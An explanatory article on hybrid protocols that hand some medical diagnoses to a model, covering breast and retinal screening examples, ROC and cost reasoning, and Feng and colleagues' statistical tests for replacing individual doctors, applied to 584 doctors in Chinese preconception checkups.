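# Replacing some human diagnoses with a model's: how hybrid protocols are designed and tested

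## What does it mean to hand only some diagnoses to a model?

A hybrid protocol is a fixed rule that divides diagnostic decisions between doctors and a model. The model is a computer program that uses images or records to estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease. Screening offers the clearest examples, because staff examine many people who feel well to find the few who are ill.

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading. Two radiologists independently read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and an arbitrator decides if they disagree about recalling the woman for further tests. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated a hybrid protocol on 249,402 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark. A commercial program scored each one from 0 to 100. Women with scores above 95.29 would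 be recalled and those with scores below 3.36 would not, without a radiologist reading either group's mammograms. For the mammograms in between, about half of the total, the simulation used the radiologists' original decisions.

The protocol would have cut human readings by 49.7% and, at the same recall rate, flagged 1.33 percentage points more of the cancers than double reading did, or roughly 27 of the 2,033 in the sample. But the researchers chose and tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms, which inflates the model's measured performance, and nobody examined the women whom only the model would have recalled. Danish guidelines also did not allow a programme to drop both readers.

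### Doctors, cases and roles

The Danish protocol sorts by case, using the score on each image to determine who decides. Scotland has done this in routine care since 2012, in its screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause people with diabetes to lose their sight. According to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020), software clears the roughly 40% of patients at lowest risk, and trained people grade the images of everyone else. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* (2024) lists the software's only two outputs as gradable with no retinopathy, or manual grading required. Because a person grades every image the software does not clear, the only error it can make on its own is to miss disease. In the Danish design, the model could also raise a false alarm on its own.

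A service can instead hand over one role in the workflow. In New South Wales, two radiologists used to read each scan. Rough (2026) reports in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* that software will now replace one of them for all first-time screens, after a staged rollout in which callbacks fell by 20%. Fewer callbacks are an improvement only if the programme still finds as many cancers, which can't be determined from the callback figure. BreastScreen NSW, which runs the programme, describes the technology as supporting radiologists rather than replacing them. Both descriptions are accurate, because the software takes over one radiologist's reading but at least one radiologist still reads every woman's images.

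The model's role can matter as much as its accuracy. Elhakim and colleagues also simulated replacing only the first reader, and then only the second, with the same model at the same cutoff. When the model replaced the first reader, they found no evidence of a change in accuracy, though more cases went to arbitration. When it replaced the second reader, the share of cancers caught fell by about 1.5 percentage points. The second readers in that region were more experienced than the first readers.

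The remaining option is to divide diagnoses by doctor. In *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) use data from pre-pregnancy checkups in China to compare each doctor's record with the model's, and give the model all future diagnoses of the doctors it outperforms. The comparison requires a statistical test because a few hundred cases measure a doctor's skill only roughly. Whether the model diagnoses a patient depends only on which doctor they would otherwise have seen, not on the details of their case.

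Real designs mix these units. In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, evaluated 17 workflows on the same group of women. In several of them, the model took over one role, that of second reader, but only for cases where it agreed with the first reader that no recall was needed. A human second reader read the rest.

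### Assistance and full automation

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes delegation, where each case goes either to a person or to the model, from assistance, where a doctor decides every case after seeing the model's output, and combination, where a formula merges the two predictions. Hybrid protocols are mostly delegation. Delegation saves doctors time on the cases given to the model, but no doctor checks those cases for the model's mistakes. Assistance still needs someone to look at every image, and its results depend on what doctors do with the advice.

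Some designs are borderline cases. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, note that radiologists read every examination in the Swedish MASAI trial. The model's score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, with the model's support. Lower-scoring images got only one reading, but a radiologist still made every decision.

Full automation removes the doctor from every case the model accepts. The usual example is IDx-DR, a program for diabetic retinopathy that American regulators have cleared to operate without a physician reading the image. Even this program leaves some patients to clinicians. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that it can accept only adults with no earlier retinopathy diagnosis, and that it must stop and refer the patient to an eye care professional if glare or poor focus spoils the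 photographs.

The word "standalone" has different meanings in this literature. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* uses it for a model that takes over all the decisions of one radiologist in a double-reading pair, while Sossavi and colleagues use it for a model with no human reader. A claim that standalone AI matched current practice could therefore refer to either arrangement.

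### Counting the errors in 1,000 patients

The table describes 1,000 invented patients, 50 of whom are ill. A model sorts them into four groups by their predicted probability of disease. The last two columns show the error rates from flagging each group together with all groups above it.

| Model's probability | Patients | Ill | Healthy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
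| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 80% | 22.1% |
| 2% | 250 | 5 | 245 | 90% | 47.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 | 100% | 100% |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the model flags. If the model flags the top two groups, it catches 40 of the 50 ill people, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags, here 210 of 950, or 22.1%. Instead of the false positive rate, medical papers often give specificity, which is one minus that rate.

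In Feng and colleagues' notation, the model flags a patient whenever the estimated probability exceeds a cutoff c. Lowering the cutoff raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The pairs of rates that the model reaches as c changes form its ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Vendors sell programs with preset cutoffs, each corresponding to a point on this curve. The program in Aberdeen came with four, ranging from the highest specificity to the highest sensitivity.

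A doctor has no adjustable cutoff like the model's, so each doctor appears as a single point. Suppose one doctor catches 70% of the ill and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy. The model with its cutoff at the 10% group does better on both counts, so it dominates that doctor. Another doctor catches 60% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. None of the model's cutoffs in the table dominates this doctor, whose point lies above the line joining the model's points. Perhaps this doctor uses information about the patients that the model does not.

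The ROC curve depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, while calibration concerns the probabilities themselves. A model is calibrated if 10% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 10% are ill, and likewise for every other probability. The invented model in the table is calibrated, since 20 of the 200 patients given 10% are ill, as are 5 of the 250 given 2%. But a model can be calibrated in a weaker sense without being useful. Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of grouping the cases, and the weakest form puts all cases in one group. A model that gives all 1,000 patients a probability of 5% is calibrated in that sense, but it doesn't help in choosing whom to test.

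### Why accuracy misleads, and what to use instead

Plain accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Declaring all 1,000 patients healthy is correct for 950 of them, an accuracy of 95%. Using the model to flag the top group gives 94%, the top two groups 78%, and the top three 54%, so judging by accuracy alone favours not using the model. The problem is worse for rarer diseases. Sossavi and colleagues put the typical prevalence of cancer in European breast screening at 0.5%, so a programme that recalled nobody would be 99.5% accurate.

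The trouble is that accuracy counts a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. Hardly anyone believes that. So give them different costs. Write c10 for the cost of leaving an ill patient unflagged and c01 for the cost of flagging a healthy one, both measured against the correct decision. For a patient who is ill with probability p:

- leaving the patient unflagged has an expected cost of p × c10;
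- flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c01.

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × c01 < p × c10. Moving the terms in p to one side gives c01 < p × (c10 + c01), and so the rule is to flag when

p > c01 / (c10 + c01).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the table, that means flagging the 10% group and leaving the 2% group alone. Counting each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 20, this policy's 10 misses and 210 false alarms add up to 410 units. Flagging only the top group gives 630, and flagging the top three gives 555. Flagging nobody, the most accurate policy, gives 1,000, the highest total of the four. Accuracy favoured flagging no one because it treats the two errors as equally bad, which puts the cutoff at 50%, higher than any group in the table reaches.

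The formula requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose the program reported a third of the true probability for everybody. The ranking and the ROC curve would not change, but the 10% group would be labeled 3.3% and fall below the cutoff. Another twenty ill patients would go home unflagged, and the cost would rise from 410 to 630. A score from 0 to 100 is not necessarily a probability. Elhakim and colleagues chose their two triage cutoffs to hold the recall rate at the level of double reading while leaving half of the screenings to radiologists, rather than deriving the cutoffs from costs.

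The ratio of 20 to 1 is a judgement about how bad each error is, not a result from the data, and doctors differ on it. In the Chinese checkups, some doctors diagnosed almost every patient as high risk and others almost never did. Feng and colleagues stress that such differences can reflect incentives as well as skill. Two doctors who read the evidence equally well will flag different numbers of patients if one of them fears a miss more. Handing their decisions to a model with a single cutoff replaces those private judgements with one that someone has to choose.

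### What an evaluation has to establish

A health service considering a hybrid protocol needs it to improve decisions on the cases handed to the model, keep decisions on the doctors' cases at least as good as before, and cause no new harm that the accuracy figures don't measure.

A model should be compared with the doctors who would otherwise have decided the cases it is given. It can do better than the average doctor and still do worse than the doctors it replaces, as the simulation of the second reader suggests. If it catches at least as much disease as they do with no more false alarms, the service doesn't have to weigh one kind of error against the other. If it catches more disease but raises more false alarms, the choice depends on how many extra false alarms there are for each extra case caught. Totals can also hide changes in which cases are caught. In all three Danish simulations,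 the new workflow missed some cancers that screening had caught and caught some that had surfaced only between screenings. This is partly due to how the two sets of cancers were defined, since the radiologists' own recalls had led to the diagnoses in the first set. Even so, the new workflow would benefit a partly different group of women.

Handing some cases to a model changes the mix that doctors read. If the model in the table cleared its lowest group, the doctors would be left with 500 patients, of whom 45 were ill, or 9% instead of 5%. They might read these cases better with more time for each, or they might come to rely on the model's sorting. Simulations that reuse old readings cannot show whether doctors' performance would change, and de Vries and colleagues say that theirs assume a changed workload does not affect it.

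In the Aberdeen evaluation, some failures that could cause harm did not show up in the accuracy figures. A coding error kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the model, and the software rejected another 1,260 examinations that fell outside its intended use. The reported results exclude both groups and cover the remaining 10,889 women. All of the women received routine double reading anyway, so nobody missed a reading. But a service that had already cut its radiologists' hours in expectation of the model's help would have had to find someone to read those images.

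## When is there enough evidence to replace a particular doctor's decisions?

Deciding which doctors' diagnoses to replace requires judging each doctor on a record of past cases. Feng and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2025) plot each doctor's record as a point and compare it with the model's whole ROC curve. The model takes over a doctor's future diagnoses only if the point is so far below the curve that chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

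A hypothetical doctor works in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill. The doctor flags 15% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, which is worse than flagging 20% of all patients at random. The doctor's point, written as (false positive rate, true positive rate), is (0.20, 0.15). Suppose the model's curve passes through (0.15, 0.27) and (0.18, 0.31).

### What a point below the curve means

Assume at first that the doctor's rates are measured without error. Moving straight up from the doctor's point to the curve keeps the false positive rate at 0.20 and raises the true positive rate, reaching the point Feng and colleagues label A. Moving straight left to the curve keeps the true positive rate at 0.15 and lowers the false positive rate, reaching the point they label B. Every point on the curve between A and B dominates the doctor.

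Among 2,000 patients, 100 are ill and 1,900 are healthy. The doctor catches 15 of the ill and raises 380 false alarms. With its threshold set at (0.18, 0.31), the model catches 31 and raises 342. The expected cost per patient, in the notation used earlier for the two errors, is

p × c10 × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − p) × c01 × false positive rate.

Between A and B, both terms are lower for the model for any positive c10 and c01, so we don't need to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Outside that range, the choice would depend on the values of c10 and c01.

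Dominance describes average performance, so the model may still miss some patients whom this doctor would have caught. The comparison also treats all missed cases as equally serious, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record how severe each case was. It would therefore underrate a doctor who caught few cases, but mainly the most severe ones.

### Why beating the average doctor proves little

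Many studies make a simpler comparison by pooling the doctors, plotting one average point and checking whether it lies below the model's curve. This is misleading whenever the doctors have different thresholds, even if they are all equally skilled.

In a simple example, a test result x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a patient with result x has the disease with probability p(x) = x. Half of all patients are then ill. A doctor who flags everyone with a result above c catches a fraction 1 − c² of the ill patients and wrongly flags a fraction (1 − c)² of the healthy ones. Suppose two doctors both read the result perfectly, but a strict one uses a cutoff of 0.8 and a lenient one uses 0.2.

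| | False positive rate | Doctors' true positive rate | Model that also reads x perfectly | A weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict doctor | 4% | 36% | 36% | 32% |
| Lenient doctor | 64% | 96% | 96% | 86% |
| Average of the two | 34% | 66% | 83% | 69% |

The last two columns give each model's true positive rate at the false positive rate in that row. The model that reads x perfectly is exactly as good as either doctor, yet it seems to beat their average by 17 percentage points. The weaker model also beats their average, even though it is worse than both doctors.

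The cause is the shape of the curve. An ROC curve built from correct probabilities is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, so a straight line between two of its points runs beneath it. The average of the two doctors lies on that line. Jensen's inequality is the general statement: if every doctor j has a false positive rate αj and a true positive rate g(αj) on the same strictly concave curve g, then

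average of g(αj) < g(average of αj)

unless all the αj are equal. The more the doctors differ in caution, the bigger the illusion.

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) points out that guidelines for pooling studies of diagnostic tests warned in 1994 that averaging the two rates separately underestimates accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that this observation "appears to have gone largely unnoticed by the literature". But researchers comparing doctors with AI mostly ignored the warning. *Docs are ROCs* cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of such publications reported separate averages.

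Oakden-Rayner and Palmer also reanalysed several famous comparisons, using a method from meta-analysis that fits a summary ROC curve through the doctors' points. In a 2017 skin cancer study by Esteva and colleagues, the average of 22 dermatologists fell inside the model's curve, which made the model look better. But judged by the shape of the fitted curve, only four of the 22 did worse than that average point. The area under an ROC curve measures how well someone ranks patients, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. It was 0.97 for the dermatologists' summary curve and 0.94 for the model, which reversed their apparent ranking. The exact figures deserve some caution because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' rates off a published graph.

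*Human Versus Machine*, a 2021 paper on the same problem, argues against drawing ROC curves for people at all. Doctors' points cluster where doctors actually work, so most of any such curve describes decisions that nobody makes. The paper is criticizing curves that join the outermost points, but the area under a fitted summary curve also depends on the regions where doctors have no points. It proposes a table that lists which doctor or model threshold has the lowest expected cost for each combination of prevalence and relative cost. In its worked example, which compares two models and 15 eye specialists, a model has the lowest expected cost for initial screening, and one of the specialists has the lowest for the follow-up of patients who screen positive. The method does not yet handle chance variation, so the best of 15 specialists on a modest set of images may just have been lucky.

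Deciding which doctors to replace doesn't require averaging them, because each doctor can be plotted as a separate point. The averaging problem can still arise in two ways. If a doctor is strict with some patients and lenient with others, their average result falls below their own best curve. The model's combined results will also fall below its own curve if a protocol runs it at a different threshold for each doctor it replaces.

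### Poor information or different incentives

A doctor's point can be low because the doctor reads the evidence badly or because the doctor weighs the two errors differently for different patients, and the data look the same in both cases. Feng and colleagues call the first a matter of information and the second a matter of incentives.

*Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same team, gives an example from pre-pregnancy checkups. The risk of a birth defect probably rises with age. But a doctor may demand stronger evidence before flagging an older couple, because a false warning might lead them to give up their chance of having a child. If the evidence required for older couples is strong enough, the doctor will flag mainly younger couples and clear older ones, and will look incompetent when these decisions are compared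 with the birth outcomes.

The 2024 version of the method contains an extreme case, using the same disease with p(x) = x. The doctor knows every patient's probability exactly, but uses a cutoff that depends on the patient:

- for x below 1/4 the cutoff is 0, so the doctor flags everyone;
- for x between 1/4 and 3/4 the cutoff is 2(x − 1/4), and x exceeds it only when x is below 1/2;
- for x above 3/4 the cutoff is 1, so the doctor flags nobody.

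Even with perfect information, the doctor does far worse than chance, because the doctor flags exactly the healthier half of the patients, those with x below 1/2. Half of all patients are ill and half are healthy. Ill patients with x below 1/2 make up 1/8 of all patients, so the true positive rate is 1/4. Healthy patients with x below 1/2 make up 3/8 of all patients, so the false positive rate is 3/4. The preprint by Feng and colleagues gives the rates as 1/8 and 3/8, but those are shares of all patients. A model that flagged the other half would catch 3/4 of the ill and wrongly flag 1/4 of the healthy.

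Nobody would defend those particular cutoffs, but the same construction works for any point below the model's curve. A fully informed doctor could end up at that point by giving false positives and false negatives weights that vary by patient. Diagnoses and outcomes alone therefore cannot prove that a doctor lacks skill, and the method needs assumptions to draw that conclusion from a point below the curve.

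### The two assumptions

Under Assumption 1, the model flags a patient when its estimate m(x) exceeds a cutoff c, and doctor j flags a patient when the doctor's own estimate qj(x, u) exceeds a cutoff cj. Here x is the recorded features of the case, and u is private information, such as something the doctor noticed in conversation. Either estimate may be wrong, and doctors may differ in caution by any amount, but each doctor must apply the same cutoff to every patient.

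Once that is excluded, a point below the model's curve is evidence about the doctor's skill. Among all rules with a given false positive rate, the one that ranks patients by their true probability of disease catches the most cases. Also knowing u cannot lower the best attainable curve, because the doctor could always ignore it. So a doctor who has a fixed cutoff and correctly uses everything the model uses must have a point on or above the model's curve. A doctor whose point is below the curve is either missing some of that information or misusing it.

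Feng and colleagues tested whether doctors who flag readily tend to see patients with a higher predicted risk, and found no strong evidence that they do. This result is useful because a doctor with unusually difficult patients could fall below a curve drawn from all the doctors' patients without being any less skilled. But the test compares doctors with one another, so it does not show that any one doctor applies the same cutoff to every patient.

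The 2019 paper examined that question more directly, using data from one province in the same checkup programme, and the result was unfavourable. The team trained one program to predict birth outcomes and another to predict the doctors' diagnoses. If doctors knew the true risks and did not adjust their cutoffs to the patient, the chance of being flagged should rise steadily with the risk. It did not, either for the two doctors the team examined closely or for all doctors pooled. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that cutoffs depend on the patient. But a fixed cutoff could produce the same pattern if the doctors misjudged the risks. The evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, for the reason the p(x) = x example shows.

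The comparison relies heavily on Assumption 1, and whether its failure matters depends on why cutoffs vary. Handing over the decisions loses something of value if the doctor is responding to what different patients want, but not if the doctor flags some patients more readily because of fees or fear of lawsuits. The 2019 paper suggests a partial remedy when the feature that shifts the cutoff is known. Evaluators can split the patients by that feature, for instance by whether they had a bad outcome in an earlier pregnancy, and compare the doctor with a separate model curve in each group. This leaves fewer cases for each comparison.

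Under Assumption 2, neither side's rule contains sampling error. For the doctor, this means they behave as if they followed one stable rule throughout the period of the data, without learning from the cases. Feng and colleagues think this is reasonable for the checkups, because doctors usually do not find out how the pregnancies ended before they diagnose the next couples. It would be less reasonable for a trainee who gets quick feedback, because their earlier decisions would no longer reflect how they diagnose now.

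Assumption 2 treats the model's ROC curve as known exactly. In the Chinese study, the curve was based on roughly 150,000 cases, compared with a median of about 400 per doctor, so nearly all the uncertainty was about the doctors. A single hospital that checks a model on its own patients will have far fewer cases for the curve. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that image classification studies had a median test set of 500 images, and concluded that common sample sizes are often too small to support claims of superior performance. If 5% of 500 patients are ill, 25 cases determine the height of the curve. *Statistical Inference of Optimal Allocations I* (Feng, Hong and Nekipelov, 2024) works out the sampling error of a curve based on estimated probabilities, which most earlier work had left out. The hospital would need to add this error to the sampling error in its estimate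 of the doctor's performance.

### How far off a doctor's record can be

A doctor's observed rates scatter around the true ones. With n cases, of which a share p are ill, the two observed rates are approximately normal and independent of each other in large samples. Their variances are

- α(1 − α) / (n(1 − p)) for the false positive rate α;
- β(1 − β) / (np) for the true positive rate β.

The difficulty comes from the second denominator, the number of ill patients. The hypothetical doctor's 400 cases include only 20 ill patients, and the doctor caught three of them. This gives a true positive rate of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.080, more than half the rate. The false positive rate is estimated from 380 healthy patients and has a standard error of 0.021.

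Choosing the model's threshold by moving straight up from the doctor's observed point to the curve fails about half the time, even if the doctor really is below the curve. This threshold matches the doctor's observed false positive rate, which is higher than the true rate in about half of all samples. In those cases, the model would raise more false alarms than the doctor does. It might still be the better choice, but it would no longer dominate the doctor, and the choice would again depend on how to weigh false alarms against missed diagnoses.

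### The ellipse rule

The first of the two rules in Feng and colleagues comes from frequentist statistics, which judges a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repeated samples. It starts by drawing an ellipse around the observed point, built so that in 95% of samples it contains the true one. The ellipse extends about 2.45 standard errors in each direction. Next comes a corner point P, which combines the lowest false positive rate anywhere in the ellipse with the highest true positive rate anywhere in it. P is a deliberately generous guess at how good the doctor might be. There are then three possibilities:

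1. P lies below the model's curve. Some stretch of the curve dominates P, and therefore dominates every point in the ellipse. The model takes over.
2. The whole ellipse lies below the curve but P lies above it. Each point in the ellipse has some threshold that beats it, but no single threshold beats them all. The doctor stays.
3. Part of the ellipse lies above the curve. The doctor stays.

Here is the invented doctor with two lengths of record and identical observed rates.

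| | 400 cases | 4,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients caught | 3 of 20 | 30 of 200 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 76 of 380 | 760 of 3,800 |
| Standard error, true positive rate | 0.080 | 0.025 |
| Standard error, false positive rate | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Corner point P | (0.15, 0.35) | (0.18, 0.21) |
| Height of the model's curve above P's false positive rate | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Decision | Doctor stays | Model takes over |

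With 400 cases, P is 0.35, which is above the curve's value of 0.27. With 4,000 cases, P is well below the curve. If the curve is roughly straight between the two known points, the decision changes at a little under 800 cases, even though nothing about the doctor has changed.

The rule limits the risk of replacing a doctor who is at least as good as the model. Such a doctor's true point is on or above the curve, and the ellipse contains that point in 95% of samples. When it does, P is also on or above the curve, because P is at least as good as every point in the ellipse, so the doctor's decisions are kept. If the samples are large enough for the approximation to hold, at most about 5% of such doctors would be replaced by chance. The rule sets no similar limit on the risk of keeping a doctor who is worse than the model, since a doctor may be kept only because their record is short.

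As a result, the model can replace one weak doctor's decisions but not those of an equally weak doctor who has seen fewer patients. Feng and colleagues call this an implicit bias towards experimenting with junior doctors. They see a possible benefit, since juniors need practice to become good seniors, but today's patients are exposed to more errors in the meantime.

The paper also describes a less demanding test, which checks only whether the doctor's true point lies below the curve. For the invented doctor with 400 cases, the test statistic is about −2, beyond the usual 5% cutoff of −1.64. The doctor would therefore fail this test but would not be replaced under the ellipse rule. Feng and colleagues do not use the test, because a service that knows only that a doctor is somewhere below the curve still does not know which threshold to use instead.

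### The Bayesian rule

Feng and colleagues prefer a rule that starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the doctor's rates chosen before seeing any data, and updates it with the doctor's record. Each past case falls into one of four groups: ill and flagged, healthy and flagged, ill and not flagged, or healthy and not flagged. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for shares that add up to one. It is convenient because updating it only requires adding the observed counts to its parameters. Feng and colleagues set all four prior parameters to 0.01, so the invented doctor's 400 cases give a posterior distribution with parameters 3.01, 76.01, 17.01 and 304.01.

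The rest is simulation:

1. Draw a large number of sets of four shares from the posterior, and turn each set into a false positive rate and a true positive rate. Each draw is one version of the doctor that fits the record.
2. For each point on the model's curve, count the share of draws that it dominates.
3. Find the point with the largest share. If that share is at least 95%, the model takes over at that threshold. Otherwise the doctor stays.

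For the invented doctor with 400 cases, the best point on the curve dominates about 92% of the draws, again assuming the curve is straight between the two known points. This is just short of the threshold for replacement, so the protocol keeps the doctor's decisions. With 4,000 cases, the share is practically 100%.

The Bayesian rule is less cautious than the ellipse rule, though both use the figure 95%. The corner point P is 2.45 standard errors from each observed rate, so the chance that the true rates are no better than P on either count is about 98.6% under the normal approximation. The ellipse rule therefore in effect requires 98.6% where the Bayesian rule requires 95%. In the Chinese data, the Bayesian rule replaced 269 of 584 doctors and the ellipse rule replaced 175, because of this difference and how the rules handle small samples.

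The 95% rule also fits into a more general scheme, in which a service picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss over all the draws. The basic version counts a loss of 1 when the model's point fails to dominate the doctor's and 0 when it does. Other versions give more credit for replacing a doctor who is far below the curve than one who is just under it. The most complete version would weigh the benefit of each good replacement against the harm of each bad one. Feng and colleagues don't go that far, because someone with medical knowledge would have to supply the numbers.

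### What 20 ill patients can show

The normal approximation behind the ellipse is poor when a record contains only 20 ill patients. For the invented doctor, the ellipse extends down to a true positive rate of about −0.05, which is impossible. The error at the upper end matters more. Suppose the doctor's true rate were one third, close to the height of the model's curve at this doctor's false positive rate. The exact binomial probability of catching three or fewer of 20 ill patients would then be about 6%, whereas the normal approximation, using the standard error of 0.080, gives about 1%. The less demanding test would have counted this doctor as below the curve, but the exact probability is too high to support that conclusion.

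Feng and colleagues recognise the problem, but consider the approximation reasonable for records of at least a few hundred cases with 5% prevalence, and less accurate for doctors whose rates are close to 0 or 1. Their view seems optimistic for a record with 20 ill patients and a rate of 0.15. They also note, correctly, that the Bayesian rule avoids the approximation, which is a good reason to prefer it.

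But with so few ill patients, the prior starts to matter. Setting its four parameters to 0.01 is a modest assumption for most doctors, but not for one who caught none of 20. Under this prior, the posterior probability that this doctor's true positive rate is below 1% is about 99%. If the parameters were 1 instead, which treats every true positive rate as equally likely before seeing the data, it would be about 19%. Missing 20 in a row is bad, but it is far from proof that a doctor would miss 99 out of 100. For the original doctor, who caught three of 20, the same change of prior lowers the best share from about 92% to about 87%. A service that used this rule on short records would want to try more than one prior and be suspicious of any replacement that depends on the choice.

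Collecting more cases solves most of this problem when enough cases are available. Feng and colleagues say that their framework suits people who make many repeated decisions and is less applicable when the action in question is rarely needed. Breast screening is closer to the second situation than its volume suggests. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a radiologist's record of 4,000 mammograms contains about 20 cancers, and the radiologist would need to read 40,000 to reach the 200 ill patients in the right-hand column of the table.

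## What happened when that test was run on 584 doctors?

Since 2010 the Chinese government has offered free checkups to couples who hope to conceive within six months. According to *Nationwide-free preconception care strategy* (Xu, Li and Zhou, 2022), clinic staff examine both partners, take their medical histories and run laboratory tests. A clinician then assesses the risk to the pregnancy, and someone later telephones to ask how the pregnancy ended. The records therefore link an identifiable doctor's decision to an outcome, as the test requires. Doctors graded each couple as normal or as high risk because of the wife, the husband or both. Feng and colleagues merged the three high-risk grades into one and compared the doctors' grades with whether the birth was abnormal.

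They began with 3,330,304 couples with pregnancy outcomes from 2014 and 2015. They dropped duplicates, couples with no recorded diagnosis and couples with more than half of their data missing, which left 1,137,010, about a third. Of these, 61,184 (5.38%) had an abnormal birth. *Assortative mating on blood type* (Hou, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same 1,137,010 couples and describes them as having become pregnant within six months of the checkup. The programme served married couples in rural areas and low-income married couples in cities.

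The couples saw 28,716 doctors, most of whom had far too few cases for anyone to judge them. The test covers the 584 doctors with more than 300 cases each, who were 2% of the doctors but made 51% of the diagnoses (584,181). The other 28,132 averaged about 20 couples and one abnormal birth each.

The test could examine only the busy doctors, and the results for these 584 may not carry over to the rest. As a group they flagged 22.6% of the couples who went on to have an abnormal birth and 20.7% of those who did not, which is hardly better than flagging couples at random. Subtracting their cases from the totals for all doctors gives rates of 34% and 27% for the others. Pooled rates are a crude measure, but the 584 seem to have told the couples apart less well than the other doctors did.

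Feng and colleagues set aside 30% of the 584 doctors' cases, 175,520 couples, to measure the results. They trained a random forest on 233,435 of the remaining cases and drew its ROC curve from the other 175,226. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, here 100, each grown on a different random sample of the cases. The area under the curve was 0.685, which is weak and far below the 0.94 of the skin cancer model discussed earlier, but the model only needed to outperform these doctors.

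### Results on the held-out couples

The Bayesian rule replaced 269 of the 584 doctors (46.1%), compared with 175 under the ellipse rule. On the held-out couples, the Bayesian rule raised the true positive rate from 0.2264 to 0.3319 and lowered the false positive rate from 0.2065 to 0.1856. Feng and colleagues report these as a 46.6% relative increase in true positives and a 10.1% relative reduction in false positives. Abnormal births made up 5.13% of these doctors' cases, so about 51 of every 1,000 couples would have one.

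| Who decides, per 1,000 couples | Abnormal births flagged, of 51 | False alarms, of 949 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 11.6 | 196 |
| Ellipse rule | 15.3 to 17.1 | 174 to 191 |
| Bayesian rule | 17.0 | 176 |
| Model takes a random 60% of all cases | 14.8 | 175 |

The ellipse rule has a range because it allows any threshold on the stretch of the curve that dominates the doctor.

Flagging five more abnormal births with twenty fewer false alarms is a real improvement. The held-out couples had about 9,000 abnormal births, too many for chance to explain the gain. Feng and colleagues chose which doctors to replace using other cases, so the gain also can't come from replacing doctors who merely had an unlucky record. But the hybrid protocol still misses 34 of the 51 abnormal births. Couples flagged by the doctors had a 5.6% chance of an abnormal birth, compared with 5.1% for all couples. Under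 the protocol the chance is 8.8%, so more than nine in ten flagged couples still have a normal birth.

The last row of the table shows how much the choice of doctors matters. The 269 replaced doctors had 59.1% of the cases. When Feng and colleagues instead gave the model a random 60% of all the doctors' cases, the protocol detected about three more abnormal births than the doctors alone, rather than five, with nearly the same number of false alarms. More than half of the gain therefore comes from using the model at all, and the rest from choosing which doctors to replace.

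Feng and colleagues ranked the doctors by how strongly the evidence favoured the model, and replaced them in that order. After half had been replaced, replacing more only lowered the false positive rate slightly. The benefit was small partly because the protocol picks a separate threshold for each doctor, which puts the combined result below the model's curve for the reason given earlier. The result stayed below the curve even with all 584 doctors replaced, so a single threshold for everybody would have caught more abnormal births at the same false positive rate.

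### Caseload and workplace

Doctors with more cases were more likely to be replaced. The replaced doctors averaged roughly 1,280 cases and the others 760. In the regression by Feng and colleagues, doubling a doctor's caseload raised the odds of replacement by about 85%. Yet caseload did not predict how well doctors performed. When the team repeated the analysis with only the 367 doctors who had at least 500 cases, the Bayesian rule replaced 54.8% of them.

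Short records can protect senior as well as junior doctors from replacement. The data include only checkups linked to two years of births, so a senior doctor who rarely did these checkups would also have a short record.

Workplace may be a better sign of skill. Township clinics, which rural residents often use, have a worse reputation than county hospitals. The Bayesian rule replaced 22 of the 43 doctors who had worked only in township clinics (51.2%) and 39.8% of the 161 who had worked only in county hospitals. Caseload does not explain the gap, because the township doctors had fewer cases on average, but chance might, because there were so few township doctors. There is slightly stronger evidence of a difference in skill between the county doctors and the 276 doctors who had worked in both settings. At the same false positive rate, the county doctors caught about 1.8 percentage points more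 of the abnormal births, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

### Which side should have to prove itself?

Both rules keep the doctor unless there is strong evidence for the model. Feng and colleagues also tried the reverse, in which the model replaces every doctor unless there is a 95% probability that the doctor is better. Only six doctors were kept when "better" meant dominating some point on the model's curve, and seven when it meant lying above the curve.

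The evidence is clear against 269 doctors and in favour of six or seven. For the other 308 or so, more than half, the outcome depends on the default. The same is true of the 28,132 doctors outside the test, whose records are too short to be conclusive either way. Reversing the default would replace nearly all of these untested doctors, even though as a group they appear to be better at diagnosis than the doctors in the test.

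Feng and colleagues give two reasons for favouring the doctors. First, the social cost of each kind of error is hard to settle, so they use statistical significance instead. Second, they think requiring overwhelming evidence partly guards against long-term health effects that their data do not cover.

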